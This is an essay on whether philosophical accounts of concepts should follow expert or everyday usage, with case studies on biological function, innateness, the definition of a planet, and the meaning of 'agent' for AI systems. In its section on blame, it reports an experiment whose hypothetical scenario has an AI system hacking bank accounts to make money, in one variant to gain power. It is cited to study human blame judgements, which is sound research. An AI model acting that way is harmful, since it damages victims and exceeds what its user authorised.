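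Although Harvey had a different concept of function, biologists can still report in their own words that he discovered the heart's function, much as a woman with a wife can report what her grandmother believed about marriage. A greater risk for Neander is that she might be wrong about biologists. Garson's *The Traditional Selected Effects Theory* offers her some support. When biologists say that the function of a zebra's stripes is to deter biting flies, they often mean to explain why zebras have stripes. This explanation would be puzzling if a function were just a useful effect, since an effect cannot bring about its own cause, but it makes sense if the stripes of earlier zebras deterred flies and those zebras left more offspring.

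But biologists may not always use "function" in this historical sense. A physiologist who measures how much blood the heart pumps in a minute may call pumping blood its function without meaning to say anything about ancestors. Many philosophers of biology now think that biologists use the word in at least two senses, one historical and one close to Cummins's. If they are right, Neander has described only part of the experts' usage.

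Millikan and Neander make different claims for their shared definition, so different discoveries would count against them. If it turned out that biologists never mean anything historical by "function", Neander would be wrong. Millikan's claim would be unaffected, just as the chemist's claim that water contains hydrogen is unaffected by the fact that most people don't think about hydrogen when they ask for water. If it turned out that natural selection had played no part in producing hearts, Millikan would be wrong about what functions are. Neander could still be right about what biologists mean, in which case the biologists would be wrong to say that hearts have functions.

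### Innateness and birdsong

Scientists did not invent the concept of innateness. They took it over from everyday speech, and Paul Griffiths, Edouard Machery and Stefan Linquist suspected that they had taken over a bad theory with it. According to this theory, every animal has an inner nature. Some of its traits express that nature, and the environment imposes the rest. If ordinary people think in this way, they should look for three signs that a trait is innate:

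- **Fixity:** the trait develops in the same way whatever the animal experiences.
- **Typicality:** all members of the species have it, or all members of one sex.
- **Teleology:** the trait has a purpose.

Griffiths, Machery and Linquist (2008), in *The Vernacular Concept of Innateness*, tested this on people who knew little biology. Birdsong suited the test because it varies so much. In some species, young males have to hear adults sing before they can sing properly, while in others they do not. The researchers wrote eight short descriptions of birds, one for each combination of the three features. In one description, the song did not depend on what the young male had heard, but different males sang different songs, and singing attracted females. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that the song was innate.

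People agreed more readily that the song was innate when it was fixed and when it was typical of the species. Whether it had a purpose made less difference. Each feature raised the rating whether or not the others were present, so people did not treat any one of them as the definition of innateness, and a song could seem fairly innate without having all three.

This pattern helps explain why philosophers' definitions of innateness have sounded right and then run into counterexamples. If an innate trait is one that is typical of the species, then the belief that water is wet is innate, because practically everyone holds it, even though people learn it from experience. Another definition counts a trait as innate if it develops whatever the environment. A rare inherited disease that no upbringing could prevent would then be as innate as having a heart, and people may well hesitate to say so.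 Each definition captures one of the signs of innateness, and its counterexample is a case in which the others are missing.

Griffiths and colleagues conclude that these definitions are unattractive both as reports of the everyday concept and as explications of it for science. Scientists who use them may draw unsupported inferences. Suppose a biologist finds that every male of some species sings the same song. She calls the song innate, and then expects a chick raised in silence to sing it too. But the males may sing alike because they all heard their fathers. She can find out only by raising a chick in silence, and calling the song innate may make that experiment seem unnecessary.

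The phrase "in the genes" can lead to the same mistake, because it can mean either that genes tightly control how a trait develops or that genetic differences explain why individuals differ. Nearly everybody is born with five fingers on each hand because genes tightly control how hands develop. But when adults have different numbers of fingers, the usual cause is an accident rather than a genetic difference.

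Griffiths and Machery want scientists to give up the concept of innateness because they think this everyday notion hinders research. Khalidi (2009), in *Should we eliminate the innate?*, replies that it can still be useful in the study of the mind. He defends a "triggering" account, on which a mental capacity is innate to the extent that the environment sets it off without supplying the information in it. If a child acquires a rich grammar after hearing only a few broken sentences, much of the grammar must have come from somewhere other than those sentences. How far a capacity is innate in this sense is a legitimate scientific question, which a psychologist can investigate without assuming that the capacity is useful or that everyone has it.

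Whether scientists can keep the word and avoid the bad inferences is an empirical question. The birdsong survey doesn't settle it, because it describes how novices reason, and biologists might know better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* discusses five explanations of why scientists still disagree about innateness, and confusion with the everyday concept is only one of them. Others are that scientists may want different kinds of explanation, or may disagree about whether the mind has special mechanisms for learning particular things.

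If Griffiths and colleagues are right, though, a philosopher who follows scientific usage here would not avoid the everyday concept, because scientists' usage already contains it. She would do better to ask scientists which property they have measured and to use a separate word for each property.

### Two centuries of planets

Critics of the International Astronomical Union also accuse scientists of adopting a folk concept. Under the definition its members approved on 24 August 2006, a planet must (a) orbit the Sun, (b) be massive enough to be nearly round and (c) have cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. A footnote lists the eight planets. Pluto meets (a) and (b) but fails (c), because it shares the Kuiper Belt with thousands of other icy bodies. A dwarf planet is a body that meets (a) and (b), fails (c) and is not a satellite.

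The vote is not a very good record of what scientists thought. According to *IAU Planet Definition* (2008), 2,412 people took part in the union's assembly in Prague, but only 424 members attended the closing session and voted. Down To Earth's *20 years of being an outcast* (2026) reports that the resolution naming Pluto a dwarf planet passed by 237 votes to 157, with 17 abstentions. Metzger and colleagues, planetary scientists who want the definition withdrawn, add that many planetary geologists do not belong to the union or go to its assemblies. A group of mostly dynamicists, who study how bodies move under gravity, had written the final version in about four days.

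Defenders of condition (c) could still appeal to precedent. Astronomers called Ceres a planet when they discovered it between Mars and Jupiter in 1801. On the usual story, they changed their minds around the middle of the century, once they had found many more asteroids in the same region. If that is right, the union only made explicit a criterion that astronomers had been using for 150 years, and applied it consistently to Pluto.

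Metzger, Sykes and colleagues (2018), in *The Reclassification of Asteroids from Planets to Non-Planets*, searched two centuries of scientific literature for this criterion. They found only one author who had used it before the recent dispute to deny that asteroids are planets. This was William Herschel, who complained in 1802 that Ceres and its neighbour Pallas were too close together to fit a supposed regularity in the spacing of the planets. He soon retreated from the argument, and nobody took it up. Other astronomers went on counting asteroids as planets. One writer in 1867 welcomed the hundredth known primary planet, and a science magazine told its readers in 1951 that there were thousands of planets.

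The researchers dated the change by counting papers. From 1801 to 1957, an average of about 44 papers used "small planet" or "minor planet" for every 100 that used "asteroid". Between 1956 and 1961 the figure fell to 11. German usage changed at about the same time. In 1953 the astronomer Gerard Kuiper had proposed that asteroids and the major planets formed in different ways, and a lot of new data soon showed that most asteroids are irregular lumps, many of them fragments of larger bodies. The researchers conclude that astronomers stopped calling asteroids planets because of what asteroids are like, not where they are. This reason does not apply to Pluto, which is round and geologically complex.

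The counts alone would be weak evidence, because a "minor planet" need not be a planet, just as a "dwarf planet" is not one under the union's definition. The quotations are more convincing. An astronomer who wrote in 1941 that asteroids are very small compared with "the other planets" plainly thought that asteroids were planets too. It is harder to establish why usage changed, since the argument depends largely on timing. Popular accounts do not yet reflect this evidence. Howells (2026), in *How do you define a planet?*, written for the members of the Planetary Society, still says that the list of planets shrank in the mid-nineteenth century because astronomers recognised the asteroids as a distinct population.

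If the study is right, the definition loses its precedent, but (c) could still be a good criterion. Zoologists had no precedent when they stopped classifying whales as fish. On Metzger and colleagues' own account, astronomers in the 1950s were right to abandon a usage that had served them for a century and a half, because they had learned more. Dynamicists could say they have since learned more about how large bodies come to dominate their orbits.

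The critics therefore also need to show that the definition fits badly with what scientists say now, and they try to do so in *Moons Are Planets*. Galileo called the moons of Jupiter planets, and astronomers continued to class moons as planets until the 1920s. The idea that planets are few, orderly and never moons developed among the wider public in the early nineteenth century, and astronomers adopted it when they had largely lost interest in planets. Since about 1960, when spacecraft began sending back detailed data, planetary scientists have again called large moons planets in their research. If this is correct, the union adopted an everyday concept and gave it a scientific-looking definition. Some of its members argued at the time that the public would not accept a long list of planets.

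Mike Brown, who discovered Eris, argues against counting Pluto as a planet because, in his view, the only scientific-sounding definition that includes Pluto also includes our Moon and many other bodies. Metzger and colleagues accept this consequence. Calling the Moon a planet is a large departure from the usage taught in schools, but they deny that school usage should decide the matter.

A deeper problem for the critics is that scientists themselves use the word "planet" differently. One dynamicist reportedly warned in 2006 that leaving orbit-clearing out of the definition would insult half of the planetary science community. Dynamicists study how a solar system holds together, so they want to know which bodies dominate their orbits, while geologists who study volcanoes and glaciers may not care whether a body orbits the Sun or Saturn. For a long time the two groups didn't notice this difference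 in usage. A definition that departs from geologists' usage may therefore agree quite well with dynamicists'.

### Putting numbers on a planet

Recent proposals try to make the definition of a planet exact. The 2006 wording excludes the roughly 6,000 known planets of other stars, because they do not orbit the Sun, and its phrase "cleared the neighbourhood" is vague. In National Geographic's *Pluto Got Demoted 20 Years Ago* (2026), a NASA scientist says that not even Earth and Jupiter have cleared their orbits, since both have asteroids nearby. Margot's *A Quantitative Criterion for Defining Planets* (2015) had already proposed using the star's mass, the body's mass and its orbital period to calculate whether the body could clear its zone within, say, the star's lifetime, instead of looking for leftover asteroids. All eight planets of the Sun pass this test, as do all the planets of other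 stars for which the figures were available.

Margot, Gladman and Yang (2024) went further in *Quantitative Criteria for Defining Planets*. According to UBC Science's *What exactly is a planet?*, they define a planet as a body that orbits one or more stars, brown dwarfs or stellar remnants and has a mass between 10²³ kilograms and 13 times that of Jupiter. (A brown dwarf is heavier than a planet but too light to be a star.) Pluto is too light by a factor of nearly eight. Jupiter's moon Ganymede is heavy enough but doesn't qualify because it orbits a planet.

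In *The Minimum Mass of Planets, Dwarf Planets, and Planetary-scale Satellites*, Russell (2025) asks how massive a body must be to count as round. He compared the measured shapes of asteroids, moons and dwarf planets and found that every body above about 5 × 10²⁰ kilograms was round, whether rock or ice, except the dwarf planet Haumea. Haumea spins once in under four hours and has stretched into an oval, but Russell counts it anyway because it has the required mass. Sixteen moons also have enough mass, and he proposes calling them "satellite planets", a name he hopes both sides of the dispute about moons can use.

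The proposals classify some familiar bodies as follows:

| Body | The 2006 definition | Margot and colleagues | Russell | Metzger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | planet | planet | planet | planet |
| Pluto | dwarf planet | not a planet | dwarf planet | planet |
| The Moon | not a planet | not a planet | satellite planet | planet |
| A body like Jupiter orbiting another star | not covered | planet | planet | planet |

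Everyone in the table could agree about the mass, shape and orbit of every body in it. Exact numbers make each definition easier to apply, but they do not show whether the geologists' or the dynamicists' definition of "planet" should be used. *Classification and Nomenclature of Planets in the Mass-Radius Plane* (2025) concludes from a plot of masses and sizes that Pluto is confirmed not to be a planet. The plot shows that Pluto is near the small end, but it does not show how small a planet may be, and a geologist would set a different limit.

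### Deferring to experts

The main argument for ranking scientists' usage first comes from Hilary Putnam. In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975) he admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. He was still talking about elms, not beeches, when he said "elm", because he relied on other people who could tell them apart. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour. Similarly, a couple buying gold wedding rings don't need to know how to test for gold as long as a jeweller does.

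One can turn this into an argument about accounts of concepts:

1. Ordinary speakers intend many of their words to apply to whatever the relevant experts would apply them to.
2. An expert's considered verdict is therefore better evidence of what such a word applies to than an ordinary speaker's verdict, even when it is the ordinary speaker who uses the word.

Therefore, when the two disagree about such a word, an account of the concept should follow the expert.

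Leonard Dung, who ranks scientific and philosophical usage above everyday usage, could argue that experts have their authority because other people defer to them, so following the experts is a way of being faithful to what everybody means. This argument is attractive because it doesn't treat ordinary speakers as fools.

But this also limits the argument to words for which people defer to experts, which can be tested by correcting them. A man who learns that his gold ring is brass stops calling it gold. A cook who learns that a green bean is botanically a fruit can keep calling it a vegetable without making a mistake, because she never meant the botanist's concept. The public kept calling whales fish long after naturalists had classified them as mammals, but eventually most people stopped.

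Responses to the vote that reclassified Pluto were mixed. Children wrote angry letters to planetariums. The astrophysicist Alice Zurlo told National Geographic that she accepts the decision and that Pluto will always be a planet to her. Metzger and colleagues think that members of the public who support the definition do so because they believe it is good science, and that many who reject it do so because they believe it is bad science. If so, both groups are willing to defer to scientists but disagree about which ones deserve deference.

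In Putnam's examples, the experts also know or can discover facts that other speakers don't know. A forester knows which trees are elms, and the jeweller can discover a fact about the rings that the couple don't know. Astronomers have no such fact to report about whether Pluto is a planet. The planetary scientist Paul Byrne, who thinks that it is, concedes in *It's been 20 years since Pluto lost planet status* (Cooper, 2026) that nature doesn't care what we call it. A layman could learn everything the experts know about Pluto and still be unsure whether to call it a planet. Trusting astronomers to choose a useful classification is therefore different from trusting a forester to tell elms from beeches.

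### Where deference gives out

Speakers can't settle usage by deferring to experts if they don't agree on who the experts are. In 2026 the head of NASA, Jared Isaacman, told a Senate committee that he wanted Pluto to be a planet again. According to NDTV's *Why Pluto Lost Planet Status As NASA Chief Urges Reconsideration*, NASA is preparing scientific papers to reopen the question. An American schoolteacher who wants to follow the experts may soon have to choose between NASA and the International Astronomical Union. The word "innate" raises a similar difficulty, because biologists and psychologists both study the traits it describes and may want to use the word for different purposes.

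For many of the concepts that interest philosophers, hardly anyone defers to experts. A woman who says she knows where she parked the car is not relying on an epistemologist to determine what "know" means. If philosophers announced that nobody knows anything about the past, she would think they had made a mistake or were using the word in a special way. Philosophers have thought harder than she has about difficult cases, and their arguments may persuade her, but she would then be accepting an argument rather than deferring to their usage as she would to a jeweller's.

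When a concept has legal consequences, experts are not the only people whose usage counts. In 1883 the United States put a duty of 10 per cent on imported vegetables but not on fruit. A New York importing firm argued that it owed nothing on its tomatoes, since a tomato is botanically a fruit. The Supreme Court accepted the botany in *Nix v. Hedden* (1893) but ruled unanimously against the firm, because people ordinarily call tomatoes vegetables and serve them with dinner rather than for dessert. There is good reason to read a tariff this way, since grocers and customs officers have to follow it and should be able to understand it without a botanist. A legislature can adopt an expert definition, but it has to decide that this would serve the purpose of the law.

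When a concept carries moral weight, experts can be right about all the facts and still lack the authority to settle how to apply it. In December 2013, doctors in Oakland, California, declared 13-year-old Jahi McMath brain-dead after complications from throat surgery. Her family did not accept that a girl with a beating heart was dead, and they moved her to New Jersey, where the law bars doctors from declaring someone dead on neurological grounds if this would violate the patient's religious beliefs. For more than four years she was legally dead in California and alive in New Jersey. Neurologists could test how much of her brain was still working. But to her family, calling her dead meant in large part that they ought to bury her, and the neurologists' expertise did not extend to that question.

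## What is the established usage of "agent" and "agency"?

Philosophers, AI researchers, software companies, lawyers and biologists apply the words "agent" and "agency" to different things, and none of these groups of experts has authority over the others. Ordinary speakers mostly use "agent" for people who sell houses, book holidays or spy, so researchers who want to learn what ordinary speakers think about agency have to look at other things they say, such as whom they blame.

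The oldest recorded sense of "agent" is broader than most of these groups need. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, the earliest known English use is in a 1471 treatise on alchemy, where an agent is a force that can act on matter. Chemists still speak of bleaching agents, and some philosophers defend a similar usage. *Agents and Their Actions*, for example, argues that there are inanimate agents. In this sense, an acid that dissolves a coin is an agent, and so is any machine that affects anything. The dispute is over whether a machine can also act in the narrower sense that applies to a woman walking to the shop but not to an acid.

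### Acting for a reason

In philosophy, the narrower sense owes most to Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) and Donald Davidson's papers from 1963 onwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* distinguishes a "standard conception", which the two shared, from a "standard theory", which grew out of Davidson's work. On the standard conception, an agent is a being that can act intentionally, which at least typically means acting for a reason. For example, a woman who crosses the road to buy milk wants milk and believes that the shop on the other side sells it. The standard theory adds that such mental states cause the action.

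Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, reaches his criterion of agency by considering how a man might spill his coffee:

- He spills it on purpose.
- He means to spill what is in his cup, but he thinks it is tea. He doesn't spill the coffee intentionally, but spilling it is still something he does.
- Somebody jiggles his hand. We can still say that he spilled the coffee, but he is not the agent.

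The man who thinks he has tea does one thing that we can describe in two ways. It is intentional as a spilling of the cup's contents and unintentional as a spilling of coffee. When somebody jiggles his hand, no description of the spilling makes it intentional. Davidson therefore proposes:

A person is the agent of an event if and only if what he did was intentional under some description.

This covers unintended consequences as well. If a man moves his finger and so flicks a switch, lights up a room and alerts a prowler, he has done all of these things, even though he had no idea that there was a prowler.

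English speakers say "he spilled the coffee" even when someone jiggled the man's hand and he wasn't the agent, so an active verb doesn't show that they regard its subject as an agent. Likewise, saying "the program deleted my files" doesn't show that they regard the program as an agent.

The standard theory also needs an account of how mental states must cause an action. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and intends to let go. The intention unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His mental state caused the movement he intended, but he did not let go intentionally. The encyclopedia calls cases like this the most serious and persistent problem for the theory.

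Critics of the theory mostly accept its clear cases. Some hold that a person can start an action for no reason and with no prior intention, as when she jumps up to dance because music has come on. Others object that a person can disown the desires that move her, and that being moved by them is then not the same as taking part. These critics agree with Davidson that an adult human being is an agent, but disagree with him about what makes her one.

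Anscombe did not use the word "agency" in her book, and Davidson used it only occasionally, always assuming that agency is essentially intentional action. Philosophers have since used the word much more widely, partly because many of them doubt that assumption.

### Animals, bacteria and groups

On the standard theory, whether an animal is an agent depends on whether it has beliefs and desires. Davidson thought that only creatures with a language have them, which excludes dogs and babies. Most people would say that a dog digs because it wants its bone, so this view departs considerably from ordinary usage. Other philosophers credit an animal with beliefs and desires whenever that best explains its behaviour.

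For the same reason, philosophers disagree about machines. Daniel Dennett holds that we may ascribe beliefs and desires to anything whose behaviour we can predict by doing so. A chess player can predict a chess engine's moves by assuming that it wants to protect its queen, so Dennett has no obvious reason to deny that it is an agent. Most defenders of the standard theory would call the engine an agent only if it had internal states that really represented the board and the goal, and they disagree about what it takes for a state to represent something.

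Simpler creatures raise the question of whether an agent needs such states. Harry Frankfurt pointed out that a spider walking across a table differs from one whose legs a boy moves with strings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places the walking spider's goal-directed movement between involuntary behaviour and intentional action.

Some theorists of biology go further and count bacteria as agents, because bacteria keep themselves alive by regulating their exchanges with their surroundings. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes research on biological agency as ranging from single cells to complex organisms. But "biological agent" also has a sense closer to the alchemist's, in which anthrax is an agent because of its effects on us. So a microbiologist who calls a bacterium an agent may not mean that it has goals.

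The bacterium is a counterexample to the standard theory only if the theory is about every kind of agency. Many philosophers now read it as an account of one central kind, intentional agency, which leaves room for simpler kinds. Jeff Sebo took this approach at a May 2026 symposium held by the Canadian research consortium IVADO. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal 2026) reports that he distinguished minimal agency, which requires goal-directed and adaptive behaviour, from intentional agency, which adds beliefs, desires and intentions, and from rational agency, which adds the ability to revise these in light of reasons. This distinction makes the disagreement about bacteria less puzzling. It also means that a philosopher who calls something an agent has to say which kind she means before anyone can check her claim against usage.

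Groups are another disputed case. Two people who carry a sofa together are each agents, but a company can adopt a plan through its own procedures, so the company itself might also be an agent. If agency requires beliefs and intentions, the company is an agent only if it has them, and philosophers disagree about whether it makes sense to say that it does.

### Acting for somebody else

In law, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another person, the principal. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention lawyers, who have duties to their clients, and company directors, who have duties to shareholders. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of US common law, both sides must agree to the arrangement and the agent must be subject to the principal's control.

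Being an agent in the philosophers' sense is neither necessary nor sufficient for being one in the legal sense. A woman who spends Sunday digging her own garden is an agent to a philosopher, but she is not legally anyone's agent. A travel company can be a customer's legal agent whether or not groups can have intentions.

The *Restatement* treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, and says it cannot be an agent. Legal scholars have since begun to ask whether the rules about an agent's authority, loyalty and use of subagents could help govern AI systems. Some have argued that such systems should be legal persons. In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle think this is unlikely to happen soon, and they fear that companies would use legal personhood to avoid liability for their products.

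An account of agency in AI doesn't have to fit the legal sense, just as an account of truth doesn't have to cover "a true friend". But the two senses are easy to confuse when a system books flights or answers letters for its user. Someone who reads that the system is her agent may assume it owes her loyalty. To avoid the confusion, one advocacy group uses two new words, "agenticity" for a system's ability to achieve complex goals with little supervision and "agentiality" for its authority to represent the user.

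### From actors to reinforcement learning

AI researchers began by using "agent" casually. Historians of the field often trace the idea to a 1958 paper by Oliver Selfridge, but an index search in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) found no publication using the word before 1973. In that year, *A Universal Modular ACTOR Formalism for Artificial Intelligence* (Hewitt, Bishop and Steiger, 1973) proposed building AI programs out of a single kind of object, the actor. A companion paper, *Actor Induction and Meta-evaluation* (Hewitt, Bishop and colleagues), describes an actor as "an active agent which plays a role on cue" according to a script. The theatrical language was a way of picturing how a program works. Numbers counted as actors, as did functions and data structures, so calling something an agent in this sense did not imply that it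 had goals.

Timaite and Castelle give several reasons why the word "agent" became popular in the 1990s. Researchers had started to divide problems among several cooperating programs, and roboticists wanted machines that could cope with a changing environment. The World Wide Web also gave people more information than they could handle, and they hoped software assistants would help. Jennings (1995) observed that people in the industry were using "agent" for anything from Microsoft's Tip Wizard, which advised Excel users, to expert systems with thousands of lines of code.

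In the same year Nicholas Jennings and Michael Wooldridge tried to bring some order to this by distinguishing a weak and a strong notion of agency. An agent in the weak sense has four properties:

- **Autonomy:** it works without direct human intervention and has some control over its own actions.
- **Social ability:** it interacts with other agents.
- **Reactivity:** it perceives its environment and responds to changes in time.
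- **Pro-activeness:** it takes the initiative in pursuing goals.

In his lecture slides *Intelligent Agents*, Wooldridge compares such a program to a secretary who can take the initiative within limits. The strong notion adds states that we normally ascribe to people, such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation, which brings it closer to the philosophers' concept. Wooldridge and Jennings warned that "agent" might become a "noise term" if nobody discussed what it meant, though they did not think researchers had to agree on a definition.

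Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, also from 1995, defines an agent much more broadly, as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. A thermostat has a sensor and a switch, so it seems to qualify. But Bent attributes a much more demanding definition to the same textbook, which requires an agent to also persist over time, adapt to change, and create and pursue goals. AI researchers can therefore cite the field's best-known textbook both for and against calling a thermostat an agent.

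They also disagree about whose goals an agent must pursue. Stan Franklin and Art Graesser (1997) hold that an autonomous agent pursues its own agenda, whereas Wooldridge (1999) requires only that an agent act autonomously to meet its design objectives. Nearly all the software people now call agents meets Wooldridge's condition, but whether any of it meets Franklin and Graesser's depends on what makes an agenda a program's own.

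Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, gives the word its most exact use. At each step *t* the agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward *r*ₜ. It learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, and aims to make its expected total reward as large as possible:

E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …], where 0 ≤ γ < 1

The factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The agent is whatever learns and chooses, and the environment is everything else. A few lines of code that learn which of two slot machines pays better can count as an agent. At the IVADO symposium, Clémence Bergerot, who works on reinforcement learning, pointed out that designers decide where such an agent ends and its environment begins, and what counts as a reward. A researcher can therefore call the program an agent without suggesting that anything matters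 to it.

van Lier (2023), in *Introducing a four-fold way to conceptualize artificial agency*, finds a similar habit among scientists who automate their experiments. They regularly refer to their systems as agents, although hardly anyone credits those systems with setting goals or reasoning about intentions. Van Lier regards this as little more than a convention at present, but still defends the word. Some laboratories run for days while software plans the next experiment, and "instrument" doesn't describe that software well. AI researchers sometimes acknowledge the difference themselves. Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, a paper from IBM Research, state that the AI community's conditions for agency are much looser than those people apply to human beings.

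### What companies call an agent

Since 2023 companies have used "agent" mainly for systems built around a large language model. Papers by Bent and by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel quote several of the companies' definitions, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and LangChain, which makes tools for building such systems. OpenAI's is strictly a definition of "agentic AI systems". Miehling and colleagues add a definition from IBM. For the most recent usage, *(No) Separation of Concerns* (Cheong, Gao and colleagues, November 2026) quotes the description that software engineers adopted for their AGENT 2027 workshop.

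| Source | What the system must be like |
|---|---|
| OpenAI (2023) | Its actions consistently contribute to goals over a long period, and nobody specified its behaviour in advance |
| Anthropic (2024) | A language model directs its own process and use of tools, and controls how it does the task |
| LangChain (2024) | A language model decides what the application does next |
| IBM Research (2025) | A language model, or one that also handles images and the like, has access to tools |
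| AGENT 2027 workshop | It shows goal-directed autonomy, reasoning, tool use, interaction and continuous evolution |

Suppose a shop's program uses a language model to classify each incoming email as an order or a complaint, then forwards the email to the right department. The model's output determines what the program does next, so the program is an agent by LangChain's definition. It is not an agent by Anthropic's definition, because a programmer fixed the steps and the model only picks between two of them. It doesn't fit OpenAI's description either, because sorting one email is not pursuing a goal over a long period.

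Suppose a system receives a report of a software fault and spends six hours reading code, running tests and trying repairs. It meets the definitions from all four companies. It may not meet the workshop's definition if "continuous evolution" means that the system has to keep changing from one job to the next. The AI researcher Andrew Ng took a similar view in 2024. He said that prompting a model once clearly doesn't make it an agent, that a system that plans and uses tools over many steps clearly is one, and that there is a grey zone in between.

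Chatbots that only answer questions are a borderline case. Most of the definitions above exclude them, but people have long called them "conversational agents", and Cheong and colleagues themselves included medical chatbots when they reviewed the philosophical literature on the ethics of AI agents. Usage of "agentic" also varies. OpenAI applies it to single systems, but in a popular description that Cheong and colleagues quote, "agentic AI" refers only to several agents working together.

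The companies' usage also excludes much of what AI researchers had called agents for decades. LangChain's definition requires a language model, so a chess engine or a robot that learned to walk by trial and error cannot satisfy it. Researchers still use the older sense, though. Bent describes two papers about "agents" from the same AI conference. The agents in one are language models that make medical decisions together, and those in the other are programs that learn to play games such as hide-and-seek.

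Philosophers have also adopted the industry's term. When Cheong and colleagues searched a major index of philosophy on 1 October 2026, they found 140 papers by professional philosophers, published since 2023, that mention "AI agent" or "agentic AI". At least one of these philosophers explicitly treats "AI agent" as a technical term that implies nothing about moral agency. A philosopher may therefore write about "AI agents" while denying that any of them are agents.

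At the symposium in May 2026, philosophers also disagreed about whether current systems are agents. Anandi Hattiangadi argued that language models are not agents in any meaningful sense, because they have no beliefs, desires or intentions. The ethicist Dominic Martin thought that an agent needs only to represent parts of the world, have goals or preferences, and act on them, so the threshold may be lower than people assume. Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre accepted that AI systems interact and adapt, but stressed that people assign them their goals. Sebo warned against holding machines to stricter standards than humans, whose own goals depend a good deal on biology and upbringing.

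### What people say about machines

People readily describe things as if they had minds. In a 1944 experiment, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of moving geometrical shapes, and most viewers described the shapes as chasing or fighting one another. The shapes had no faces, so movement alone was enough to prompt these descriptions. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues found that people apply social rules to computers even when they know the computers aren't human. These results show how little it takes to make people talk as if things had minds, but neither shows that anyone believes triangles or computers have desires.

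When people consider the matter more carefully, they treat having a mind as more than one thing. In 2007 Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner asked people to compare characters such as a man, a baby, a dog and a robot. The answers varied along two dimensions. The psychologists called one "experience", which includes feeling hunger and pain, and the other "agency", which includes planning and self-control. People credited the baby with much experience and little agency, and the robot with some agency and hardly any experience. The psychologists chose the label "agency" themselves and did not ask people about the word.

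Timaite and Castelle describe an experiment by Fabian Anicker and Golo Flaßhoff in which some people regarded a chatbot as an agent after talking to it and others did not.

Blame may be better evidence than casual description, because people don't usually blame something for what it couldn't help. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments with English speakers in Britain and the United States. In the basic story, a user tells an AI system to make money, and the system decides to do so by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome.

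The first 50 participants gave the AI an average of 80 for causing the losses, 78 for blame and 68 for foresight. The user received 42, 45 and 38. In two further experiments, with about 160 people each, Carro and Lagnado varied the instruction and also swapped the roles of human and machine. The average ratings for blame were:

| Instruction | Blame for whoever gave it | Blame for whoever hacked the accounts |
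|---|---|---|
| Human tells AI to hack accounts | 87 | 47 |
| AI tells human to hack accounts | 57 | 87 |
| Human tells AI to make money | 50 | 74 |
| AI tells human to make money | 26 | 94 |

Participants blamed an AI that hacked accounts on instructions 40 points less than a human who did the same. The gap fell to 20 points when the hacker had chosen the method. Participants seem to have treated the AI that followed instructions partly as a tool, and the AI that found its own method more like a person. When the AI also chose its own goal, after concluding that money would bring it power, its blame stayed at about 73. So choosing the method mattered a great deal to these participants, but choosing the goal made no clear difference. Some philosophers, by contrast, think a system's goals are decisive.

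A high rating may sometimes reflect only the sense in which people blame the weather for a cancelled flight. The ratings for foresight are harder to explain this way, since nobody thinks the weather can foresee anything. But the stories described the AI as choosing and deciding, so participants may simply have accepted that description.

The ratings also depended on how the story divided up the machine. In one experiment, a language model made the plan and a separate "agentic tool" carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, the tool received 79 for blame, the language model 70 and the user 28. The user's rating was 50 when the machine was a single system, although the user had done the same thing in both stories. Adding a developer who had skipped the security tests also lowered the user's ratings but left the AI's largely unchanged.

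Earlier studies disagree on whether people blame machines more or less than humans. In the studies Carro and Lagnado survey, people blamed self-driving cars more than the humans involved, judged humans and AI about equally in medical cases, and, in a story about farming, blamed a robot less than a human or a company that had made the same decision. One study found that people blamed an AI more when they thought it had a mind. Ordinary people therefore have no single view of machines that an account of agency could match.

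Timaite and Castelle go further, arguing from the variation in such judgements that agency is a status people grant to something when they hold it answerable for what it does, rather than a property it has to some degree. This fairly describes how a company or a self-driving car comes to be answerable in law, but it is less convincing as an argument about agency in general. People's judgements can vary even when the fact they are judging doesn't depend on them, as when juries differ over whether a defendant committed a crime.

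### How settled is the usage?

Since 2023, the typical AI agent has changed from a program that learned to act in a game or simulation to a language model with tools. The idea of an agent has changed less. Both kinds of system take in information, act on it and pursue a goal without step-by-step instructions, much as Wooldridge and Jennings required in 1995.

Researchers have never agreed on a definition of "agent", and Bent thinks that the term has lost its usefulness and proposes a new definition. But a community can have an established usage without an agreed definition, just as Næss's interviewees could use "true" without agreeing about what truth is. Established usage depends more on whether people agree about which cases the word applies to and draw similar conclusions from it.

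By that standard, the industry's usage is established for systems that use tools to work on a task for hours, but not for email sorters and chatbots. Even that usage is only about three years old, and definitions that mention language models will probably become outdated if engineers find another way to build such systems. The usage in reinforcement learning is older and more stable, but it refers only to a role in a mathematical model.

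The conclusions people draw from the word "agent" differ more between communities than within them. An engineer who learns that a program is an agent expects it to act without asking at every step, and checks what it has permission to do. A philosopher of action concludes that the program has reasons for what it does. A lawyer asks who the principal is. Anyone who claims that an account of agency agrees with established usage must therefore say whose usage they mean.

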